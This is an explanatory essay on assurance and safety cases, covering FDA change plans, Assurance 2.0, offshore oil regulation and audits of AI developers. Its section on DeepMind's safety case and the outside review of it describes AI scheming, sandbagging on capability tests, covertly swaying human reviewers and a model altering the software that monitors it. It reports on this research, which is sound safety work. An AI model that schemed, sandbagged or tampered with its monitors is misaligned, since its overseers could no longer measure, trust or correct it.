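In 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, the power to approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application. Previously, medical device regulators could either require a new application for every significant update to an AI product, which discourages improvement, or let manufacturers change approved products without review.

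The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, from December 2024, asks for three parts:

- Description of modifications: the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- Modification protocol: how it will develop, test and release them, including the results that an update must achieve.
- Impact assessment: the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

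For example, the manufacturer of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it every year on recent records. The protocol could require an AUC of at least 0.80 on new patients, using only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis. If an update reached only 0.78, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. If the FDA had authorised the device only for adults, the manufacturer also could not use the plan to extend the model to children, because changes must stay within the intended use.

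Such a plan is close to an assurance case for updates that do not exist yet. Its evidence is mostly about the process, since nobody can test a future model, and the protocol provides evidence about the product later. The plan covers changes the manufacturer makes, not changes in a hospital's patients or habits. The Epic results from Michigan and Emory suggest that a hospital needs to run its own test even after an update passes the manufacturer's test.

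The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning while in use. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider planned it and documented it at the first assessment.

Perhaps neither rule covers the invented hospital's assistant, but the hospital could put the same idea into its contract. The contract could let the supplier change the layout of the letters after giving notice. It could let the supplier correct a known fault once the new version had passed a check of 300 drafts that included examples of the fault. If the supplier replaced the underlying model, the hospital would repeat the full test and reopen every claim that depended on the old model.

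## How can an outsider test a case, and how confident can anyone be in it?

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to go into service, so they tend to notice evidence that supports their case. The invented hospital could update its case for years without catching a mistake that its writers made at the start. An outsider has less reason to overlook that mistake, but needs a method for examining the argument and enough information to do so.

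### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter way to build and examine assurance cases. In an ordinary case, the supporting claims may only suggest that the claim above them is true. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to guarantee it, because a gap in the reasoning can hide a danger.

Suppose the hospital argues that it has controlled the risks of a wrong patient, a wrong dose and a missing warning, and that the assistant is therefore acceptably safe. This follows only if there are no other serious hazards. Assurance 2.0 requires the writers to state that condition as a "side-claim" and support it, perhaps with the records of their STPA. CAE and GSN allow writers to leave this warrant unstated, but a reviewer can challenge it directly once it is written down.

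Evidence needs two claims, one about what somebody measured and one about what the measurement means. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the difference with the wartime question of where to add armour to American aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the count covered only planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

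Much of this reasoning recurs across cases. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to work it out once, as a separate "theory" with stated conditions, and then reuse it. A theory of letter audits might require a random sample from every clinic and an agreed definition of a serious error. Other hospitals could adopt it, and a reviewer would only have to check that they had met the conditions. The invented hospital's first audit would not have met them because it covered only four clinics.

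The writers should also ask how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the claim were false. One measure of this comes from British codebreaking in the Second World War:

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

A random audit of 1,000 drafts will find exactly three with a serious error about 22 per cent of the time if the true rate is 3 in 1,000, and about 0.7 per cent of the time if it is 10 in 1,000. The hospital's result is therefore about 30 times as likely at the lower rate, which makes it strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one in the clinics sampled. It provides almost no evidence about the other clinics, because the clinicians would have found the same three errors however badly the assistant performed there.

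Finally, the writers must look for defeaters as deliberately as engineers look for hazards, and record them. They can find some by writing a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false. They can then show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or openly accept it as a small remaining doubt. The search ends when "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion". Deciding when to stop is a judgement that depends on the imagination of the people who searched.

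This standard is especially hard to meet for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly have in mind systems such as flight controls. They think justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a large language model.

### DeepMind's two-branch argument

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's own use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two branches:

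- Top claim: the model could not cause severe harm in this use, even if it was misaligned.
  - Abilities needed: to cause severe harm, it would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
    - Stealth: ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill.
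    - Awareness: experts agree that a scheming model would need it.
  - Abilities missing: the model lacks at least one of the two.
    - Stealth: it performed worse than humans on a set of five tests.
    - Awareness: it failed a set of 11 tests.

DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of the two abilities, which is much easier than proving that its goals are good. If the stealth tests turned out to be misleading, the conclusion could still rest on the awareness tests, provided that a scheming model needs both abilities.

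### What six outsiders found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months. They relied on published documents, except that DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone to avoid adopting the others' opinions. Bloomfield helped devise Assurance 2.0, so the review illustrates the method more than it independently tests it.

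The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" in the case meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and monitors. They drew their own diagram of a working system with 11 components, including the people who set its tasks and approve its output. By their account, DeepMind had tested only one component, the language model. The others can supply an ability that the model lacks. For example, an engineer's instructions may include where the model is running, so it does not have to work that out.

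It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services used by billions of people. DeepMind had not defined severe harm either, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from a single incident.

They also objected that the case had no proper period of validity. They acknowledge in an appendix to the review that DeepMind limited the case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but specified no measurable sign that would end it sooner. This matters because the case depends on the model being weak at planning and awareness, which the company is trying to improve because they make a model more useful.

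To test the claim about stealth, the reviewers looked for ordinary errors that had caused severe harm under normal oversight. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

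Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it does not count as a counterexample. CrowdStrike's loss does, and one counterexample is enough to refute the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they show only that normal checks can let through a disastrous change that nobody is trying to hide. DeepMind could reply that a model would still need stealth to carry out a long campaign of sabotage, but that is narrower than its original claim.

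The 11 awareness tests provided less evidence than 11 independent tests would. Nine of them checked much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with good awareness would still fail any one test half the time because it gives up too easily. It would fail all of 11 independent tests only once in 2,048 attempts, but it would fail all of three independent tests once in eight.

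A capable model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and DeepMind had not ruled this out. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model does badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

### The counter-cases

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases. In them, they argue that DeepMind has not shown that Gemini can't cause severe harm, not that it will. One counter-case develops the objections to the tests, and the other two concern what surrounds the model.

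The counter-case on human oversight gives reasons to doubt the assumption that an AI at work will be watched at least as well as a human employee. DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, how fast they must respond or who can switch it off. An AI can produce more work than people can read, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers may defer to the AI, as doctors did in the experiments on wrong advice. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection in 35 to 56 per cent of attempts. If the model helps to write the software that monitors it, that software is no longer an independent check.

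The counter-case on product-only assurance argues that tests of a model cannot justify using it without evidence about the organisation. Barrett and colleagues identify four gaps, any of which could be enough to undermine the case:

- Versions: results for one version may not apply after an update.
- Test software: nobody has independently checked it, and a model with access to the company's code might be able to alter it.
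- Governance: DeepMind describes no one with the authority to resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight.
- Competence: the case contains no evidence that the people responsible for it have the right skills and learn from incidents.

This demand is reasonable when the risk is a rare catastrophe that nobody can measure directly. But it makes the outsider's job harder, because only someone inside the company can check whether a veto works, whereas anyone with access to a model can repeat a published test.

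Barrett and colleagues praised the case for its clear structure, its thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to publish those tests for others to use. They found DeepMind unusually open about the case's weaknesses, and DeepMind had already identified half of the 20 defeaters they list. They judged the case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that or meant it as research, where an incomplete argument is a much smaller fault.

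The review took about four person-months. Many of its findings were apparent, at least in outline, when the six reviewers first read the case, especially to those with experience of AI and safety assurance. A hospital could therefore learn a lot by asking two or three experienced outsiders to spend a day looking for flaws in its case. If the definitions are missing, they can send the case back before anyone spends months assessing the evidence.

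### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

A hospital board may want to know how confident it can be in the whole case. Suppose the argument has ten independent steps, all of which must be right, and the writers are 95 per cent confident in each. Confidence in the chain is then

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60 per cent. If the steps are not independent, the answer could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. It is 95 if all ten would fail in the same circumstances, and 50 if each would fail in different ones, because the ten doubts of 5 per cent then add up.

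Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend calculating confidence in a case's top claim from confidence in the claims that support it. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend this in general, because the calculated confidence falls as the argument gets longer and is nearly always very low for the top claim. They now choose the formula according to how the supporting claims are related.

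An example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an earlier paper by Barrett and others, shows how much the choice matters. The top claim is that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. It must detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day (48 per cent confidence), revise the safety case within five days (81 per cent) and take the system offline within another day (56 per cent). The same three figures can give very different answers:

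| Assumed relation between the claims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each step depends on the one before | 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 | 22% |
| All are needed, and each would fail in different circumstances | 1 − (0.52 + 0.19 + 0.44), but not below 0 | 0% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | average of the three | 62% |
| Each independently supports the same conclusion | 1 − (0.52 × 0.19 × 0.44) | 96% |

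The correct figure is 22 per cent, because the company cannot respond to an attack it has not detected. A writer who chose the last formula would report 96 per cent from the same evidence.

Bayesian methods start from a prior degree of confidence and revise it as evidence arrives. A Bayesian belief network does this for claims that affect one another. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that has passed its tests, which can mislead if the specification is wrong or the program that marks the results is unreliable. With the figures they assume, faulty software passes 33 per cent of the time. Checking first that the specification is clear enough to test against lowers this to 13 per cent. They admit that the figures were "plucked from the air", but engineers can still use the exercise to see which weakness to fix.

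The same example shows that a high final figure may come mostly from the starting assumptions. The assumed figures imply 98.5 per cent confidence that the software is correct before any tests are run, and passing the tests raises this only to 99.5 per cent.

Prior confidence makes it possible to certify aircraft. Regulators want less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours, and showing this by tests alone would take about 115,000 years. If engineers are already 95 per cent confident that the software has no critical faults, then after a period without failures they can expect roughly ten times as long without one. Users of a language model can't start with that confidence, because they already know that it makes serious errors.

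Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, are much more sceptical in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They examined 12 methods and got implausible results from every method after slightly changing its inventors' examples. In one example, a system is safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. In other methods, one very weak claim had little effect when combined with 19 strong ones.

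Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody should calculate confidence until reviewers have accepted the reasoning. A reviewer would reject an argument whose list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete. Their formula would also give a confidence close to zero, because it multiplies the result by confidence in the list.

That answers the objection about arithmetic, but a more basic one remains. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of these methods gives trustworthy results when working safety engineers use it. The methods' inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer, not a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise show that their new method gives sensible results in examples, but not that cases with 95 per cent confidence turn out right 95 per cent of the time.

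Other researchers want to replace the single figure. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses separate scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. These distinguish an untested claim from one with strong evidence for and against it, but someone still has to choose the scores.

Reviewers can instead describe the strength of each piece of evidence in words. Barrett and colleagues did this for DeepMind's tests, using five grades from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They gave no numerical estimates in their main findings because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise for making them look at it from several angles, but did not find its output directly useful.

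Both words and numbers can mislead people about risk. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the American decision to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, when people understood a "fair chance" of success differently. They also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously concerned about the seals in cold weather.

The hospital should use numbers for things it can count, such as errors in drafts, and put them inside the claims. For the case as a whole, a statement of the weakest step would tell the board more than "87 per cent". Rough figures are still useful for seeing how much depends on the case being right. Suppose the case puts the yearly probability of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its argument is wrong and the true probability is 1 in 100. The overall probability is

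0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken, so another good reviewer may be worth more than another control.

### Who may look inside?

A reviewer can only check what the developer lets them see. In rail, independent assessors examine a supplier's documents as part of an established approval process, but outside assessors of the most advanced AI models have mostly depended on developers choosing to give them access.

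In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In March 2026, it reviewed a second report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Barrett and colleagues describe these reviews as the closest work to their own, but note that their own contact with the developer was limited.

Two companies have since given outsiders a more permanent role. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

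OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Embedded assessors could settle several questions that DeepMind's reviewers could not, such as which tools the model can use and whether anyone reads the alerts. But they work by agreement with the company they assess, whereas a bank examiner has legal powers and works for the state. A company that chooses its assessors can decline to renew an agreement after a critical report. METR also now works inside both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect both assessments. Readers of a report should therefore look for a statement of what lay outside the agreed scope, and for the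 assessor's own judgement of whether the redactions change the conclusion.

California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety policy, does little to change this. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they are not required to hire any. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until the state does, much of the verification will depend on access that developers grant voluntarily. Qualified people are also in demand both at AI companies and among those who check the companies' claims. One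 of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

Even a thorough outside test is of little use if the system tested differs from the one in service. Barrett and colleagues want developers to identify the exact versions of the model and its monitors, describe their settings, and show that the safeguards were running in the place the case describes. They also want trusted reviewers to be able to run the tests themselves where possible.

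A developer could let outsiders confirm the model's version with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file is altered. The developer would publish the hash of the tested model, and an embedded assessor would calculate the hash of the model in service and compare the two. The assessor would have to check the tools and settings separately. A hospital that uses the model over the internet doesn't hold the model file, so it can't calculate the hash itself. It could ask for the assessor's signed confirmation with each new version, and keep running its own fixed set of notes through the model to check for changes between confirmations.

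## Do assurance cases make institutions safer?

Nobody has shown that assurance cases make institutions safer. Several evaluations suggest that writing a case makes an organisation examine hazards it had neglected, but most of them record opinions of safety cases rather than numbers of accidents. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three researchers at York, reported finding "very little research" on whether safety cases work. Researchers at York devised GSN, a notation for safety cases, so the three had no reason to understate the evidence.

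### North Sea oil

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Britain's offshore oil industry, where every platform and drilling rig has needed a safety case since the mid-1990s. For the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), researchers at Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. The Executive did not help choose the companies and received only anonymous results, so the managers could speak fairly freely.

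Most managers supported the rules and said they now thought about risk more systematically. But only 9 of the 21 companies said the rules had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 named the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster as the main influence. Managers expected fewer accidents in the long run but could not separate the effect of the rules from other causes.

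Workers told the researchers that they felt more confident about offshore safety, which is a benefit only if the confidence is justified. Rae and Alexander's *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* uses the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people unjustified confidence.

HSE also reported a substantial fall in risk. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* estimates that the average risk to an individual fell by about 70 per cent, based on a sample of the operators' own figures. These were calculated risks, not counts of deaths or injuries. A calculated risk can fall because a company builds a fire wall or because its consultants assume that pipes leak less often.

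By the end of November 1995, HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations and refused none. It accepted many of them only after the operators had committed to major improvements, so the lack of refusals does not necessarily mean that approval was automatic. The improvements are better evidence of safety than the approvals because an inspector can check them on site.

HSE estimated the cost to the industry at between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, including repairs and alterations. That is about £5 million to £6 million for each of the 225 installations. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins ask whether the same money would have prevented more harm if spent on other safety work, a question the evaluation does not answer.

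### Why accident trends don't settle it

Disasters are too rare to show within a few decades whether rules requiring assurance cases make them less frequent. Suppose that a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha happened every 20 years on average before the rules. Even if the rules changed nothing, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no such disaster in the next 20 years. It would take 60 years without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen.

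Governments tend to introduce safety cases just after a disaster, so the years before the rules look unusually bad and later years look better whether or not the rules help. Other changes happen at the same time. For example, the Piper Alpha inquiry made 106 recommendations, and separate rules in 1989 required emergency valves on pipelines.

Minor injuries are common enough to count, but they are a poor guide to major accidents, because a company can reduce slips and falls on a platform while its gas pipes corrode.

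Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA and criticizes safety cases, wrote that industries such as offshore oil had "much higher accident rates" after adopting safety cases. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objects that she gives no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. Wilkinson had helped to develop the British rules, so he was not neutral. His data also start in the late 1990s, several years after the rules took effect, so they can't be used to compare safety before and after.

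Comparing countries is also hard. In *NYTimes*, an email discussion among safety engineers, Leveson (2014) points out that Britain had an excellent workplace safety record at least 100 years before it had safety cases. A fair test needs a similar industry without the rules, which usually doesn't exist. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* had to compare a later offshore rule with a hypothetical in which the previous arrangement had continued.

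### Reviews, fallacies and experiments

Later reviews also depend mainly on opinion. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review in which the consultancy Vectra found "good support" for the view that the offshore rules improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before preparing the case. Vectra found mixed views about the effect on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The UK government's review of its 2015 offshore rules also drew on surveys, workshops and interviews.

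In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), the consultants Thompson and Taylor think that offshore safety cases have become too long to be useful to the people who work on the installations. Some are 800 to 1,000 pages long and must cover even lavatories and washbasins. The number of regulations grew from 17 to 41 between 1992 and 2015. Thompson and Taylor still believe that writing a case during design reduces risk, but they call this "widely accepted" without giving data.

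In 2012 the Health Foundation, a British charity, reviewed how industry used safety cases and what they might offer healthcare. It expected them to help clinicians think about risk in a structured way and state things they usually leave unsaid. It also warned that the wrong people might write them, and that they might become a paper exercise remote from everyday work.

THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety* evaluates the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the sequences of care that patients go through. The programme ran from 2011 to 2016. Safety management is arguably less mature in healthcare than in older safety-critical industries, so experience from oil platforms may not apply to hospitals.

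In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields. Rinehart's 2017 follow-up listed seven claims people make for assurance cases, including that they allocate responsibility better than earlier methods. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that the follow-up relied entirely on published literature and interviewees' accounts of their own work, and they think the seven claims are too broad to test. The hospital could test a narrower claim by asking staff, in clinics with and without a safety case, who has the power to switch the assistant off.

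Reviewers can also check a case for known fallacies, which Greenwell and colleagues studied in 2006. Reviewers can use a list of fallacies as prompts, but the list does not show how common the fallacies are or whether systems with fallacious cases have more accidents.

Experiments could answer some of these questions. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes one that tested whether the notation people use affects the structure of the arguments they write. To test the effect on readers, a hospital group could plant the same ten flaws in an outline and in a GSN diagram, give each version to 20 reviewers, and count the flaws they find.

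### Leveson's objection

Leveson's main objection is to the task of arguing that a system is safe, which is how she defines a "safety case" in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", whether or not it is. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to prove safety notice the evidence that supports them and interpret doubtful evidence in their favour. This doesn't require dishonesty, and more effort can make it worse, because a diligent writer finds more support.

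This may be why the invented hospital first tested its assistant in the four clinics with the best notes, although someone looking for hazards would have started with the clinics that had the worst notes.

Writing arguments also takes time. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. It cites the Nimrod safety case, which Leveson also uses as evidence against the whole method. But the judge who investigated the Nimrod accident concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented it.

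Hawkins accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and counters it by searching for challenges at every level of the tree. Counter-cases, as in Assurance 2.0, take this idea further.

Another reply is to separate the author from the reviewer. Hawkins adds an independent review, and Wilkinson says the British and Australian offshore rules rely on a rigorous challenge from the regulator for this reason. Leveson doubts this would work in the United States, where she expects regulators to lack the money and people to judge such arguments. Qualified assessors are also scarce in AI, which makes review a serious difficulty there too.

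Starting the case during design also helps, because a team that finds a problem early can change the design. A team that writes its case after the system is finished is under pressure to defend what it has built. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that safety cases always come at the end, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible risk.

These replies are sensible, but their supporters are more confident than the evidence warrants. Hawkins's insulin pump example shows how to use his method, but not how much bias it removes.

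### Fixed rules and hazard analysis

Leveson argues that a fixed process avoids the bias because the company does not choose what to show the regulator. She gives SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for preventing the loss of submarines, as an example of safety without safety cases. She also reports that some American companies want safety cases to escape the strict procedures they now follow.

Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, challenged her on this. He argued that every form of regulation is open to confirmation bias, because the developer always supplies the evidence. Records can show that a review took place without showing that anyone found the faults. On his project, which employed 50 people for three years, the rail standards prescribed both the engineering process and the safety case. At the end he checked that every hazard in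 the hazard log had evidence of a correction.

Leveson objects to letting a company choose its own methods and then argue that they were good enough. She replied that she does not object to a safety case that is a final report on prescribed work, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

The three approaches would give the hospital different work to do:

| Approach | What the hospital does | Main advantage | Likely failure |
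|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | follows a national list of controls for letters drafted by AI | inspectors can check it easily | the list omits a danger found only in this hospital |
| Hazard analysis | looks for unsafe actions by staff, managers and software | the search is for danger from the start | nobody uses the findings to decide anything |
| Assurance case | argues that its controls are enough for this use | readers can see what the decision depends on | the writers select favourable evidence |

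Fixed rules work best when many organisations do nearly the same thing. Wilkinson says they suit American nuclear submarines because one navy runs a few similar types, while oil platforms differ greatly in design and ownership. Hospitals that use the same assistant for the same letters are more like the submarine fleet. They could share rules on version control and on checking doses, and write an argument only for local conditions, such as the quality of their notes.

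The evidence for hazard analysis also has a gap. Leveson reports that STPA, a hazard analysis method, found so many ways for an American missile defence system to launch by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. On a Japanese cargo spacecraft, it identified causes of hazards that an older method had missed. These examples suggest that STPA is good at finding hazards, but they come from its inventor and do not show that its users have fewer accidents.

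Hospitals could test a combination of these approaches, because serious errors in letters are frequent enough to count. Suppose that 40 hospitals follow the same rules and carry out the same hazard analysis, and that 20 of them, chosen at random, also write an assurance case. Clinicians later check 1,000 approved letters from each hospital. If hospitals without a case send out 37 serious errors in every 10,000 letters and hospitals with one send out 20, the clinicians should find about 74 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 500. Hospitals differ, so a real trial would probably need more than 40, but it would measure harm more directly than a survey of managers.

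### Did the AI laboratories borrow only the name?

AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power. That comparison doesn't support AI safety cases if they leave out the methods those industries use. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases largely omit these methods, mainly systematic hazard analysis and work across the whole life of the system.

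An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophic harm, which they describe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that learns the wrong goal. They ask whether this becomes a hazard only when the possible damage is that large, and who decides. A hazard log would include it much earlier, along with smaller harms such as a model that flatters users and reinforces their biases.

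They also show how the work could begin before a model exists. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from helping people make biological weapons but cannot remove everything relevant from the training data. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a further safeguard because that training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk for a duty holder to accept or reduce.

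The researchers they criticise work at AI companies, independent groups and the UK's AI Security Institute, and have often described their work as provisional, publishing "sketches" and "templates" and listing open problems. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still largely unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like. Clymer and colleagues focused on the decision to deploy a model, but said developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training.

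Developers have good reason to start with inability arguments, which claim that a model can't cause a particular harm even if it tries. An aircraft maker can list hazards from a century of accidents, but nobody has such a record for a model that might deceive its developers. An inability argument lets developers put off the harder question of what the model would try to do. Publishing even a rough version also gives other people specific claims to criticize, as reviewers did with Google DeepMind's case.

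That defends the sketches as research, but not as grounds for releasing a model. A company that uses one to make a real decision also needs the hazard analysis and development records. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 partly meet this need by calling for structured safety documents during training. Feakins and colleagues have not shown that their own approach would succeed either. In their example, they argue that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe, but they cover only two of many possible hazards and take their evidence from existing research.

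The complaint about missing hazard analysis applies even more strongly to ordinary deployments. People already know what can go wrong with a clinic letter or a tender, and staff can draw up a hazard log before they buy anything, so a hospital or ministry cannot excuse a missing analysis by saying the risks are new.

### Can anyone make a sound case for a dangerous model?

Some AI safety researchers have more basic doubts. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, urged companies to concentrate on risk reports instead of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues describe him as arguing that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse about risk, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

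Risk reports and safety cases still encourage different habits. In a risk report, the hospital might write that about seven letters a week from its clinics contain a serious error. In a safety case, it has to argue that this number is acceptable, which gives it a reason to look for a lower estimate. A hospital can reduce this temptation by publishing the estimate before anyone writes the argument.

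*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a proposal for slowing AI development. The proposal would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development until it had dealt with any objections. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while under great pressure to let AI progress continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

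Even a perfect test of each deployment would not satisfy him. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the method for making it, before the company deployed anything. A company that waits until a model is nearly too dangerous may also be unable to stop in time. He would prefer direct limits now, such as a six-month delay before companies use new models for AI research, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment.

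Much of this depends on how auditors would behave. If no sound case is possible and the auditors are strict, they will reject every dangerous model, and the proposal will work as a ban. It will fail in the way Westover fears only if they give in and approve such models. The history of safety cases gives his fear some support, since an independent adviser signed off the Nimrod aircraft's safety case without reading the reports. That history is weaker evidence about auditors with legal powers and secure funding, but none of the frontier laboratories' outside assessors yet has both.

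The hospital can count errors, limit what the assistant can access and go back to writing letters by hand, so his claim that a sound case is impossible does not apply to the clinic letters. His warning about pressure still applies, because a manager who has promised to save doctors' time will want the case approved. Both points would apply if a ministry gave a highly capable model wide access to its computer systems.

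Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing audits too early. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Most of all, she wants much more concrete evidence from the companies and from outside investigators, who should publish as much of it as they can.

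Publishing evidence would let competitors copy safety methods that work, and let scientists with no stake in a company's success join the discussion. It would also expose weak evaluators, because readers could compare a conclusion with the facts behind it. Cotra accepts that publication has limits. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

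This is a good order of work for frontier models, though a company that must decide next month has to rely on the evidence it already has. Auditors need not wait, since an auditor inside a company can also find evidence and press for its publication. A hospital, by contrast, can define serious errors and have outsiders check its count of them straight away. It can't publish patients' letters, but it could publish the definition, the number of drafts checked, the errors found in each type of clinic and anonymised examples of the worst mistakes. Another hospital could then repeat the count on its own letters before deciding whether to buy the same assistant.
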